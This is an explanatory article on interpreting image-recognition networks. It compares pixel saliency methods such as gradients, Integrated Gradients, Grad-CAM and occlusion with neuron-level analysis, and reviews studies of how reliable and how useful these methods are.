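# Explaining image-recognition networks by their neurons rather than by pixel saliency maps

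## How an image network represents a picture, and two questions to ask of it

An image-recognition network is a computer program that takes a photograph as a grid of numbers and outputs a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "Pomeranian" or "tennis ball". Training adjusts millions of internal numbers, called weights, until the scores fit a large collection of labelled photographs. Because nobody writes the network's rules by hand and the weights come with no explanation of what they do, a network can be very accurate even when its builders cannot say why it gave a particular answer.

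Researchers have two main ways to explain an image-recognition network's answer. A saliency map is a heatmap over one photograph that marks the pixels or regions the answer depended on. Neuron-level analysis examines what the network's internal components, called neurons, respond to and how they affect the answer. Both methods depend on how a network turns a picture into a score.

### From pixels to class scores

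Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, ran a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball through a classifier whose sizes they give in full. It had learned 1,000 classes from 1.3 million pictures in ImageNet, a public collection of labelled images. The input is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 150,528 numbers, none of which indicates a dog on its own.

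The first layer slides 96 small detectors, called filters, across the crop. Each filter has 147 weights, one for every colour value in a window seven pixels square. At each position, the network multiplies the values in the window by the weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero (a step called ReLU). It then moves the window two pixels and repeats the calculation. After that, the network keeps only the largest result in each small neighbourhood and evens out the strengths across filters, which leaves 96 grids of 55 by 55 numbers. Each number is called an activation, and each grid, which holds one filter's output across the crop, is called a channel. Zeiler and Fergus call it a feature map.

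Four more layers of this kind follow, each taking the previous layer's grids as its input. The grids get smaller and more numerous, until the last of these layers outputs 256 channels of 6 by 6 positions. The patterns that activate the channels also change. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, and layer 3 to text and textures such as mesh. Layer 4 had channels for dog faces and birds' legs. Layer 5 responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in widely varying poses.

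Next come two fully connected layers, where every neuron draws on all the numbers below it and the grid disappears. The last layer then gives one raw score per class, the logit. To get probabilities the network applies a function called softmax: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the probability of class *c* is

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k),

where S_c is the logit of class *c* and the sum runs over all classes.

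The difference between a logit and a probability matters for explanation because a class's probability also depends on the other classes' logits. Suppose a network has two classes, "Pomeranian" with a logit of 5 and "tennis ball" with a logit of 3. The probability of "Pomeranian" is about 88%. If the ball's logit falls to 1, that probability rises to about 98%, though the evidence for a Pomeranian has not changed. When Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) synthesized pictures to represent a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, they maximized the logit, because an optimizer can raise a class's probability just by lowering the other classes' logits. They also tried maximizing the probability, but the pictures were less distinct.

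### The block of activations, and what counts as a neuron

The layers between the pixels and the logits are called hidden layers. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article built around the image classifier GoogLeNet, represents a hidden layer as a cube. Two of its axes are positions in the image, and the third is the channel, with one channel for each detector. A slice at one position contains every detector's response to one patch of the photograph, while a slice at one channel contains one detector's responses across the whole image. Each cell contains one detector's response at one position.

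A neuron is easy to define in the simplest kind of network, where it takes in several numbers and outputs one. In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) give a toy example in which the activations 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 reach a neuron with weights −1.22, −0.03 and 3.05. The weighted sum is −0.244 − 0.012 + 1.83, or about 1.57, which ReLU leaves unchanged because it is positive.

In convolutional networks, which slide filters over an image, "neuron" can mean either a whole channel or one cell of the block, depending on the paper, as Feucht and Bau point out. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses it for the cell, and so counts tens of thousands of neurons in a layer with hundreds of channels. Confusing the two can lead a reader to misjudge a claim badly, because switching off a cell removes a detector from one spot in the picture, while switching off a channel removes it everywhere.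 From here on, "neuron" in a convolutional network means a whole channel, and "cell" means a single entry.

Vision transformers, the other main design, cut the photograph into square patches instead of sliding filters across it, and keep a list of numbers for each patch. Their blocks alternate between attention, which moves information among patches, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each patch's list separately. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) mostly studies ViT-B16, which has 12 blocks and 768 numbers per patch. Its feed-forward layers widen each list to 3,072 numbers before narrowing it again. The same entry taken from every patch's list is the counterpart of a channel, one detector's response across the picture. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) likewise locates neurons in the feed-forward layer, at the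 output of the first of its two linear steps.

It matters where in the network we look. When Ghiasi and colleagues synthesized images to excite the 768-number lists that attention uses, they got noise-like patterns that nobody could interpret, but the wider feed-forward lists gave recognizable images. They guess that the network packs too many concepts into 768 numbers, so single entries respond to several unrelated things.

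Position inside a transformer mostly still corresponds to position in the picture, even though any patch can influence any other from the first block onwards. One neuron in layer 5 responded strongly to nearly every patch of gravel in a photograph and not to the lizard sitting on it. The last layer is different. A neuron there that responded to shopping carts was active almost evenly across the whole image. Ghiasi and colleagues tested how far this mixing goes by applying the final classification step to single patches instead of the special summary token normally used. Accuracy averaged 75.75%, against 84.20% for the normal model. By that stage nearly every patch holds enough information to classify the whole picture, so a heatmap of a last-layer neuron is poor evidence about location.

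Detectors progress from simple to complex in both designs. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports detectors for colours and lines in early layers and for objects in later ones, based on annotators' labels across all layers of three transformer models. These detectors were learned combinations of neurons, which human judges found easier to interpret than the raw neurons.

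### Gradients

Most explanation methods use a gradient. For each input to a calculation, the gradient gives the rate at which the output changes when that input rises very slightly and the others stay fixed. In the toy neuron above, the gradient is the three weights. Raising the third input by 0.1 increases the output by 0.305, while raising the first by 0.1 lowers it by 0.122. The sign of each entry gives the direction of the effect, and the size gives its strength.

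For a whole network, the logit is a much more complicated function of the pixels, but a linear approximation still works close to any particular photograph, and the gradient's entries are its slopes. Simonyan and colleagues describe the pixels with the largest entries as those that need to change the least to affect the score the most. One backward pass through the network, as used in training, computes the entries for all 150,528 inputs at once. The pass can also stop at a hidden layer, where it gives the sensitivity of the logit to each activation, or start from a hidden neuron instead of a logit.

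A gradient describes how the output responds to very slight changes around one point, so it can be a bad guide to what happens if an input changes a lot or is removed. If the toy neuron's third input drops from 0.6 to 0.05, its weighted sum turns negative and ReLU outputs zero. Small changes to any input then have no effect, so the whole gradient is zero, even though the weights haven't changed.

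### Where the evidence lay, and what the network detected there

Zeiler and Fergus asked two questions about the Pomeranian photograph. They slid a grey square over it and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. With the face hidden and the ball still visible, the network classified the photograph as "tennis ball". The experiment shows which part of the photograph the network relied on, but not whether it had detected fur, eyes, a muzzle or the outline of a head, since the same square covers all of these.

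So they also took the layer-5 channel that responded most strongly to the photograph and traced the pattern that drove it. The channel responded to dog faces, and covering the dog's face reduced its activity. In this case, the part of the photograph that mattered ("where") matched the pattern the channel detects ("what").

In two other photographs, the strongest layer-5 channel and the classifier responded to different things. On a picture of a car, the channel responded to text on the bodywork, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. On a picture that included an Afghan hound, the channel responded to faces, while the classifier depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus explain the mismatch by noting that the classifier uses many channels. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, goes further and describes the neuron responses as seemingly uncorrelated with the classifier's sensitivity,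 which fits the car and the hound but not the Pomeranian. Three photographs are too few to establish how often the two differ, but they show that the most active neuron need not be the one that determined the answer. The questions "what did the network detect?" and "what did it use?" therefore need separate evidence.

A heatmap adds up the block of activations over all channels at each position, so it shows which positions mattered but not which detectors were involved. Scoring each channel identifies the detectors without locating them in the picture. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives the example of a labrador photograph, where it is useful to learn that a floppy-ear detector contributed to the answer, and more useful to learn where in the photograph it was active. Some methods aim to show both. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance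 Propagation* (2022) gives each channel a relevance score for a single prediction and then draws a separate heatmap for each channel of interest.

### Explaining one prediction or one component

An explanation can also be local, covering one answer, or global, covering how a model or one of its parts behaves over all inputs. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, give an example of what a global explanation can hide. Their classifier used petal and sepal measurements to separate the species *Iris versicolor* from two others. It distinguished *Iris setosa* from *versicolor* because its petals were smaller, and *Iris virginica* because its petals were larger. Both explanations are correct, but averaging them over all the flowers could cancel them out.

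A single example can also mislead. Zeiler and Fergus collected the nine image patches that most excited one layer-5 channel. The patches seemed to have little in common. When Zeiler and Fergus traced the activations back to the pixels in all nine, they found that the channel was responding to the grass in the background, not the objects in the foreground. Anyone who had only one of those photographs would probably have named the channel after the object.

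Saliency maps are local, meaning that each explains one output for one image. Most descriptions of neurons are global, because "this channel detects dog faces" is a claim about every photograph the network might be given. To explain a single prediction in terms of a neuron, the neuron's description must therefore be right in general, and the neuron must have contributed to that prediction.

### From the cat's cortex to the heatmap

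Asking what a single neuron responds to is a practice that comes from neuroscience. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, lowered fine electrodes into the visual cortex of 24 anaesthetized cats and shone patterns of light on their retinas. They recorded several hundred cells and studied 45 of them for two to nine hours each. Most had a receptive field, a restricted area of the retina from which light could alter the cell's firing. One cell responded vigorously to a narrow vertical slit of light and not at all to the same slit turned horizontal. A spot covering the cell's entire receptive field also had no effect, because it lit excitatory and inhibitory regions together and their effects cancelled out.

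Luck played a part in Hubel and Wiesel's discovery. According to Haueis (2016) in *The life of the cortical column*, they had spent hours in 1958 showing one cell light and dark spots when it suddenly fired in a burst as they slid a glass slide into the instrument. The cell had responded to the moving shadow of the slide's edge. Hubel and Wiesel later proposed that cells with simple preferences feed cells with more complex ones, and in 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network with layers arranged in this way, a forerunner of convolutional networks. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) compare the search for single-concept neurons with an old hypothesis from neuroscience that the brain has "gnostic cells", each devoted to something as specific as one's grandmother. They caution that nothing guarantees such a one-to-one match between neurons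 and concepts in artificial networks.

In an artificial network, the experimenter can read every activation exactly and can compute a better stimulus instead of finding one by chance. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues started from random pixels and followed the gradient of one hidden neuron's activation to an image that excited it strongly. This was an early form of what is now called feature visualization. To their surprise, most random starts led to roughly the same pattern in small networks trained on handwritten digits and patches of natural images. In the same year, Baehrens and colleagues used the gradient of a class probability to explain single decisions, mainly for classifiers other than deep networks.

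Interest grew quickly after the convolutional network AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin. Zeiler and Fergus published their work in November 2013, and Simonyan and colleagues followed a month later with a paper that included both saliency maps and a synthesized picture of each class. The second paper also proved that Zeiler and Fergus's method of tracing a neuron's activation back to the pixels is nearly the same calculation as a gradient, differing only at the ReLU step. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) used a backward pass from a single neuron to show which part of an image had activated it, after finding that the Zeiler and Fergus method gave no sharp, recognizable structure for the higher layers of a network without max-pooling.

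So the two lines of work shared much of their mathematics from early on. A backward pass from a class logit yields a saliency map, while one from a hidden neuron yields a picture of what excited that neuron. Saliency still drew more attention at first. Davies and Khakzar connect this with the field's focus at the time on classification, where the pressing question was why a model had given a particular output. They date the turn towards internal representations to the rise of large models trained without labels.

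## What a saliency map computes, and how well it holds up

A backward pass from a class logit produces one number for every colour value in the photograph. Software usually drops the signs of these numbers and combines the three colours at each pixel to make a heatmap. Several formulas can produce such a heatmap, and they can give different answers even for a model with a single input, although the heatmap looks like a direct view of what the network relied on.

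### From slopes to scores

The plain gradient gives each input value x_i the score

∂S_c / ∂x_i,

where S_c is the logit of class *c*. This score measures sensitivity, which can be zero even for a pixel that the answer depends on.

Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the pixel's value:

x_i · ∂S_c / ∂x_i.

If the logit were a weighted sum of the pixels, each of these products would be exactly what its pixel added to the sum. In a deep network the slope varies, so the product only estimates how far the logit would fall if the pixel's value dropped to zero. Any pixel with a value of zero also gets a score of zero, which is a problem if dark areas are part of the evidence.

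Both formulas fail on a very simple function:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient and the gradient times the input are both 0. But changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0, so the input made a difference. Researchers call this problem saturation.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deals with saturation by averaging the gradient along a route. The user first picks a baseline image *b* to represent the absence of evidence, often an all-black picture. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the photograph and gives each input value the score

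(x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S_c/∂x_i (b + α(x − b)) dα,

where α is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the photograph. In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over a few dozen points. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the route and 0 for the second half. The average slope is therefore 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole difference between f(2) and f(0).

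With a baseline of 1.5, though, the output is already 1 at the start of the route and the slope is 0 all the way, so the score is 0. Integrated Gradients divides up the difference between the outputs for this image and a chosen baseline image, so its scores mean little to a reader who doesn't know the baseline.

### Scoring regions

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Let A^k_ij be the activation of channel *k* at position (i, j), and Z the number of positions. The method first gives each channel a weight, the average gradient of the logit over the channel's grid:

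w_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c / ∂A^k_ij.

It then adds up the grids, each multiplied by its weight, and replaces negative totals with zero:

map_ij = ReLU(Σ_k w_k A^k_ij).

Grad-CAM gives a position a high score if channels that favour the class are active there. The resulting map is coarse. The last convolutional layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network has 6 by 6 grids, so Grad-CAM would score only 36 cells, then stretch the map to the size of the photograph.

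Other methods don't need gradients and only run the network on altered pictures. One is occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus did with a grey square. Another is RISE (2018), which uses thousands of masks to cover random parts of the picture. Each pixel's score is the average class probability over the masks that left it visible, so a pixel scores highly if the network tends to recognize the class when that pixel is visible.

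Occlusion is easy to interpret because it shows how the output changes when a particular patch replaces a particular region of the image. However, it can miss evidence that appears twice. If either of two dogs in a photograph is enough for the network to answer "dog", covering them one at a time changes the output little, and neither looks important. RISE is less prone to this problem because some of its masks hide both dogs at once.

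### What the formulas take for granted

Since nobody knows the correct map for a real network, researchers have tried to choose between formulas by listing properties, called axioms, that a good formula should have. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys these axioms. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline. Sensitivity requires a nonzero score for any feature that changes the prediction. The plain gradient violates this in the example above. Implementation invariance requires two networks that always give the same outputs to receive the same scores, even if their internal workings differ.

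Integrated Gradients satisfies all three. SHAP, another popular method, is also complete. Using an idea from game theory, it averages the change in output from adding a feature over the possible sets of other features already present. This requires a rule for replacing absent features, such as using values from a reference image or values that fit the rest of the picture. These two rules give different scores when features depend on each other, as neighbouring pixels do.

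Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes such assumptions, and they trace many disagreements between methods to these assumptions. They cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Maps can disagree without any of them being wrong, since a slope and a share of a difference are different quantities, but the disagreement makes a heatmap published without its method, baseline and settings very hard to interpret.

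### Maps that survive the destruction of the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested maps without needing to know the correct one. They reasoned that a map of what a network has learned should change if the network loses that learning. So they replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the logits and working down towards the pixels. At each stage they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. They did the same with smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing).

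The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should, but the Guided Backpropagation maps did not, even when every weight was random. Guided Backpropagation, the variant of the gradient from *Striving for Simplicity*, discards negative signals at each ReLU in the backward pass and produces sharp, attractive pictures.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the correlation between old and new signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Without signs, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomization. Adebayo and colleagues explain that both formulas multiply a gradient by the picture (or by its difference from the baseline), so the picture shows through even if the gradient is noise. Many published heatmaps drop the signs, which makes the damage harder to see.

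A second test used networks trained on the digit and clothing pictures with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorize each picture's label. These networks reached over 95% accuracy in training and did no better than guessing on new pictures. The gradient maps again changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit, and the digit's shape was still clearly visible in the Integrated Gradients maps.

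Some of the maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues show how this can happen in a network with one small filter, a ReLU and a sum. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the ReLUs around it are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is the same throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is too. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge appears in the map whatever the filter's weights are.

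Defenders of saliency maps can point out that the gradient and Grad-CAM, two of the most widely used methods, passed both tests. Newer methods reportedly pass the weight test too. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024), for example, introduces a method whose maps lost their correlation with the originals as more of a ResNet-18 was randomized. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low rank correlations for a transformer designed to be interpretable, though the Pearson correlation showed more similarity. The paper takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test can expose one way a map can be wrong, but it can't establish that much, because a formula that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass.

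*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects to the test itself, arguing that the outcome depends on the images used. Its experiments used images built to contain more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. This allowed the maps to differ. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation now highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. On that evidence, the tests give no reason to prefer one method to the other.

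I think the two results are compatible.

Guided Backpropagation's maps can depend on the network's weights when the task requires choosing between objects, yet randomizing the weights can leave its map of a junco nearly unchanged. A reader can't tell from the map of an ordinary photograph whether it depends on the weights.

### Shifting the input

A year before the randomization tests, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, had kept the network's behaviour fixed and changed how the pictures were encoded. They trained a network on MNIST with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a copy for values from −1 to 0. If *m* is the shift, *w* a first-layer neuron's weights and b₁ the constant it adds, the copy uses b₂ = b₁ − w·m. The shift then cancels out:

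w·(x + m) + b₂ = w·x + b₁.

The two networks have the same weights and give the same output for every digit, so an explanation of the output should be the same for both. Gradient maps did not differ between the networks, and neither did Guided Backpropagation maps. Gradient times input gave different maps, because the shifted pixel values enter the product. Integrated Gradients with an all-zeros baseline also gave different maps.

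The one-input example shows why. If we subtract 2 from every input and adjust the function to keep its outputs the same, x = 2 becomes 0 and the output is still 1. But the input now equals the zero baseline, so Integrated Gradients gives a score of 0 instead of 1.

Using the darkest pixel value in the data as the baseline solved the problem for this shift, because the baseline moved with the pictures. This baseline failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, and the checkerboard appeared in the heatmaps. They also used a drawing of a cat to construct a shift that would make gradient times input show a pattern they chose.

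Integrated Gradients gives the same scores for any shift, including the checkerboard, if the user applies the same shift to the baseline as to the pictures. The failure can therefore be seen as a mistake in using the method, but avoiding it requires knowing the right baseline, which the formula doesn't supply. Kindermans and colleagues add that a strange heatmap is at least visible in a picture, while the same error in a model of sound or language could be hard to notice.

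### What complete scores cannot settle

Completeness sounds like a guarantee of quality. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that it can get in the way. Suppose that someone wants to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. Take three models of a single input, each with output 0 at x = 0 and output 1 at x = 2:

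- f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is flat near 2;
- g(x) = x/2, which is rising there;
- h(x), which climbs in a straight line to 1.5 at x = 1.5 and then falls just as steeply, passing through 1 at x = 2.

With one input and a baseline of 0, completeness requires a score of 1 in all three cases, so you can't tell from the score whether the output would rise, fall or stay the same.

The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It applies to methods that are complete and linear, meaning that when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood, and that the family of models includes certain piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks of reasonable size do. Under these conditions, for any behaviour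 near the image and any feature score, there is a model that has both.

Bilodeau and colleagues express the consequence as a limit on any test that uses only the scores to choose between two hypotheses about the model. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, both in the worst case over the models allowed. The theorem says that

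specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, so no such test can guarantee better results than guessing. This limit applies to the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable on trained networks. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10). They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and used the scores to predict either the direction of the change in output or whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method they tried was close to guessing.

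The image experiments treated each pixel as a feature and sampled ten per picture. People read heatmaps by region, so the experiments are weaker evidence about whether a bright patch over a dog's face is meaningful. The theorem, however, extends to groups of features.

The impossibility proof covers only complete and linear attribution methods, so it does not apply to the plain gradient or Grad-CAM, neither of which is complete. Sarpong and Commey overstate the result when they summarize it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, in a small enough neighbourhood, the gradient always distinguishes a model that is sensitive to a feature from one that is not. Problems arise when someone uses the gradient to predict the effect of a large change.

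For larger changes, they recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then running the model on altered inputs. The number of runs needed depends heavily on how many features may change together. Suppose a model's output can change no faster than its input, and the question is whether changing features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, about five runs are enough to detect such an effect with 90% probability for one feature, but ten features require roughly 20,000 runs.

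Two other impossibility results concern features that carry overlapping information, as neighbouring pixels do. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features fail even on very simple functions if the features include one correlated group, and that scores for whole groups can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking that puts all such features in order can be both faithful to the model and stable. If two features are nearly interchangeable, one good model may rely on the first and an equally good model on the second. A ranking faithful to each model must then change from one to the other, so it isn't stable. This matters most to someone who wants to learn which features are important in general. It matters less for explaining one particular network, because a faithful ranking should change when the network does.

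### Whether heatmaps help people predict a network

A heatmap could be mathematically imperfect and still teach people how a network behaves. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, using a model that answers questions about photographs. Each of 280 online workers saw 100 photographs paired with the same question, such as "What room is this?", and predicted either whether the model would answer correctly or its exact answer. The first 50 photographs were for practice and the rest were the test.

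Workers who were told what the model had done after each practice guess later predicted its exact answer 51% of the time, compared with 21% for workers without feedback. Feedback also raised accuracy at predicting the model's mistakes from about 63% to 76%. Adding Grad-CAM maps or maps of the model's attention made no statistically significant difference, with or without feedback. The researchers had found, when they tried the tasks themselves, that it was easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

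The maps did contain information about when the model would fail, though the workers evidently couldn't extract it by looking. A small network that predicted failures from the question and the Grad-CAM map was right 73% of the time, compared with 65% for one that used the question and general image features.

In a second study, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found a small benefit from saliency maps. They asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would recognize the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's results. Half also saw heatmaps of the examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer.

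Participants who saw heatmaps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045). Over 14 photographs, that is less than one extra correct prediction per person. The heatmaps had a much clearer effect on what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to, 84% of those listed by the heatmap group were things a map could highlight, such as legs or an outline, compared with 55% in the other group. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that heatmaps draw attention away from properties such as contrast and lighting, which affect the whole picture and so can't be highlighted in a particular place.

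Across all groups, people did worst on the photographs the network got wrong. They correctly predicted 37% of its misses and 47% of its false alarms, because they tended to assume it would be right. The heatmaps of examples it had missed helped little because they usually highlighted almost nothing.

Both studies set a demanding test, because each heatmap explains one output and participants had to generalize from such explanations to new images. A poor result therefore doesn't show that the maps were wrong about the images they covered, but it is evidence against the idea that looking at a few heatmaps will teach people when to trust a network. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) connected these studies with the randomization tests. Gradient-based maps emphasize edges, which also attract the human eye, so a map can look sensible whether or not it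 reflects the model. They suggested that this could be why the maps helped people so little, and made a similar criticism of research on single neurons.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

The networks in those early studies are old. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested whether larger networks give better maps. They used five methods to produce maps for 11 networks, including two vision transformers, with between 7 million and 303 million adjustable numbers. They then compared the maps with outlines of the relevant regions, which were pets in photographs and signs of disease in two sets of chest X-rays. If an outline covers 1,000 pixels, their main measure is the share of the map's 1,000 highest-scoring pixels that fall inside it.

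Larger networks did not reliably score higher. On the pet photographs, Grad-CAM scored 0.37 for the small ResNet-18 and 0.32 for the largest transformer, although both classified the pictures almost perfectly. The best result was 0.46, from a mid-sized network pretrained on ImageNet. The pets cover about 30% of the picture on average, so ranking the pixels at random would score about 0.30. On X-rays of collapsed lungs, where the outlines cover only 1.4% of the image, no combination of network and method scored above 0.033.

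Low scores like these may mean that the map describes the network poorly, or that it correctly shows the network relying on something outside the outline. Cedro and Chlebus note that the second explanation may apply to their results, and a later section covers using heatmaps to find such shortcuts. Overlap with an outline measures how well the map agrees with a person's view of the evidence, not how faithful it is to the network.

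Artificial images reduce this ambiguity because the researcher decides which pixels determine the label. *AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) uses a benchmark of 8-by-8-pixel images in which the label depends on a four-pixel shape. The shape is brighter than its surroundings in the simplest task, multiplies the background values in another, and appears at a random place and angle in a third. The paper also uses rendered scenes of metal and rubber objects, which a ResNet-18 was trained to classify by the more common material. The scores below measure overlap between the map and the relevant pixels, where 1 is perfect. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the image with random noise added.

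| Task | Random map | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter shape | 0.059 | 0.201 | 0.218 | 0.181 | 0.113 |
| Shape multiplies background | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.048 | 0.165 | 0.014 |
| Shape moves and rotates | 0.061 | 0.225 | 0.540 | 0.242 | 0.098 |
| Metal or rubber objects | 0.130 | 0.124 | 0.109 | 0.179 | 0.129 |

Integrated Gradients was by far the best of these methods when the shape moved, and worse than a random map when the shape multiplied the background. Every method failed on a fourth task with the tiny images, where the label depended on a combination of values that no single pixel reveals. Grad-CAM scored low partly because its grid had only 3 by 3 positions for the tiny images and 2 by 2 for the rendered scenes. Katakam was also promoting a rival method, which did best on some tasks and failed on others. Even so, the wide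 range of scores for Integrated Gradients is evidence against the idea that one formula is the most accurate on every task.

The rendered scenes also showed that two common measures of map quality, deletion and insertion, can miss real differences between maps. RISE popularized both measures. Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels first and checks how quickly the class probability falls, while insertion adds them first to an empty picture and checks how quickly it rises. On the rendered scenes, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and a random map all received the same scores, 0.479 for deletion and 0.503 for insertion. Yet the highest-scoring pixel landed on a relevant object 29% of the time with Integrated Gradients and 16% of the time with the random map. Removing pixels also creates pictures unlike any the network saw in training, which may cause part of the fall in probability.

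*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading a map by the question it is meant to answer. The paper distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and from the broader "Why dog?". Fur texture, for example, might separate the two breeds but be irrelevant to telling a dog from a cat. The comparative question is easy to pose with gradients, by taking the gradient of the husky logit minus the shih-tzu logit so that pixels that raise both equally cancel out. Deletion and insertion normally track the probability of one class, so they can't show whether a map separates that class from a particular alternative. The paper proposes measures that track the gap between two classes as the highlighted pixels are removed.

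Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, ask which part of a picture is enough to preserve a network's output. Their method, SEAMS, keeps the pixels selected by a mask and replaces the rest with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same image. It adjusts the mask to keep the output close to the original while penalizing large masks. A pixel with a steep gradient may be unnecessary because the same evidence appears elsewhere in the picture. For the same photograph, preserving a class probability led to a different mask than preserving the network's internal summary of the picture. When Trędowicz and colleagues compared networks of different designs, the masks preserved the outputs about equally well but often kept different parts of the image.

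## The argument for explaining with neurons instead of pixels

Gradient maps, masks and Grad-CAM all credit a network's output to pixels or areas of a picture. In March 2018, Chris Olah, Arvind Satyanarayan and five colleagues argued in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that these are the wrong things to credit. If GoogLeNet labels a photograph "labrador retriever", they would rather know whether the floppy ear it detected at some position mattered than whether the colour of a particular pixel did. Only some of their complaints about heatmaps are reasons to use neurons.

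### The complaints about heatmaps

A pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it. A black pixel can belong to a labrador's nose, a tyre or a shadow, and a reader can't tell which from that pixel's score alone.

Pixel scores can also be wrong when pixels act together. In *XRAI*, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) imagined an image of two pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. The class score is 1 only when both are at 127. At the other points of a 20-by-20 grid of brightness values, the class score is a random number between 0 and 0.5, and a smooth surface joins the points. At the peak, a small change to either pixel makes the class score drop sharply, so both pixels matter equally, but the gradient is zero for both. Integrated Gradients also sometimes gave one pixel a score of zero, because its path from the baseline crosses the random part of the surface, far from the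 image being explained.

Olah and colleagues also object that pixels are not robust to simple changes in brightness or contrast. Brightening a photograph of a labrador changes nearly every pixel value, though the photograph still shows the same dog. The article has no experiment on this, but the experiment with shifted digits by Kindermans and colleagues gives the objection some support. An explanation computed from hidden activations would be the same for both networks in that experiment. The plain gradient was also the same for both, however, so the experiment counts against formulas that multiply by pixel values more than against pixels in general. A change in brightness can also alter the activations of a network's neurons if nobody adjusts the network to compensate.

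There are also far more layers of calculation between a brown pixel and the "labrador" logit than between a floppy-ear detector and that logit. This difference affects the accuracy of attribution as well as its readability.

The complaint that a saliency map shows one class at a time seems weaker. The article's alternative calculates the effect of each position in a hidden layer on all 1,000 classes and compresses the results into a colour, so a reader can point at a position and see which classes it supports. But software could do the same with pixels, or map the difference between two logits, as Elisha and colleagues do for husky and shih-tzu.

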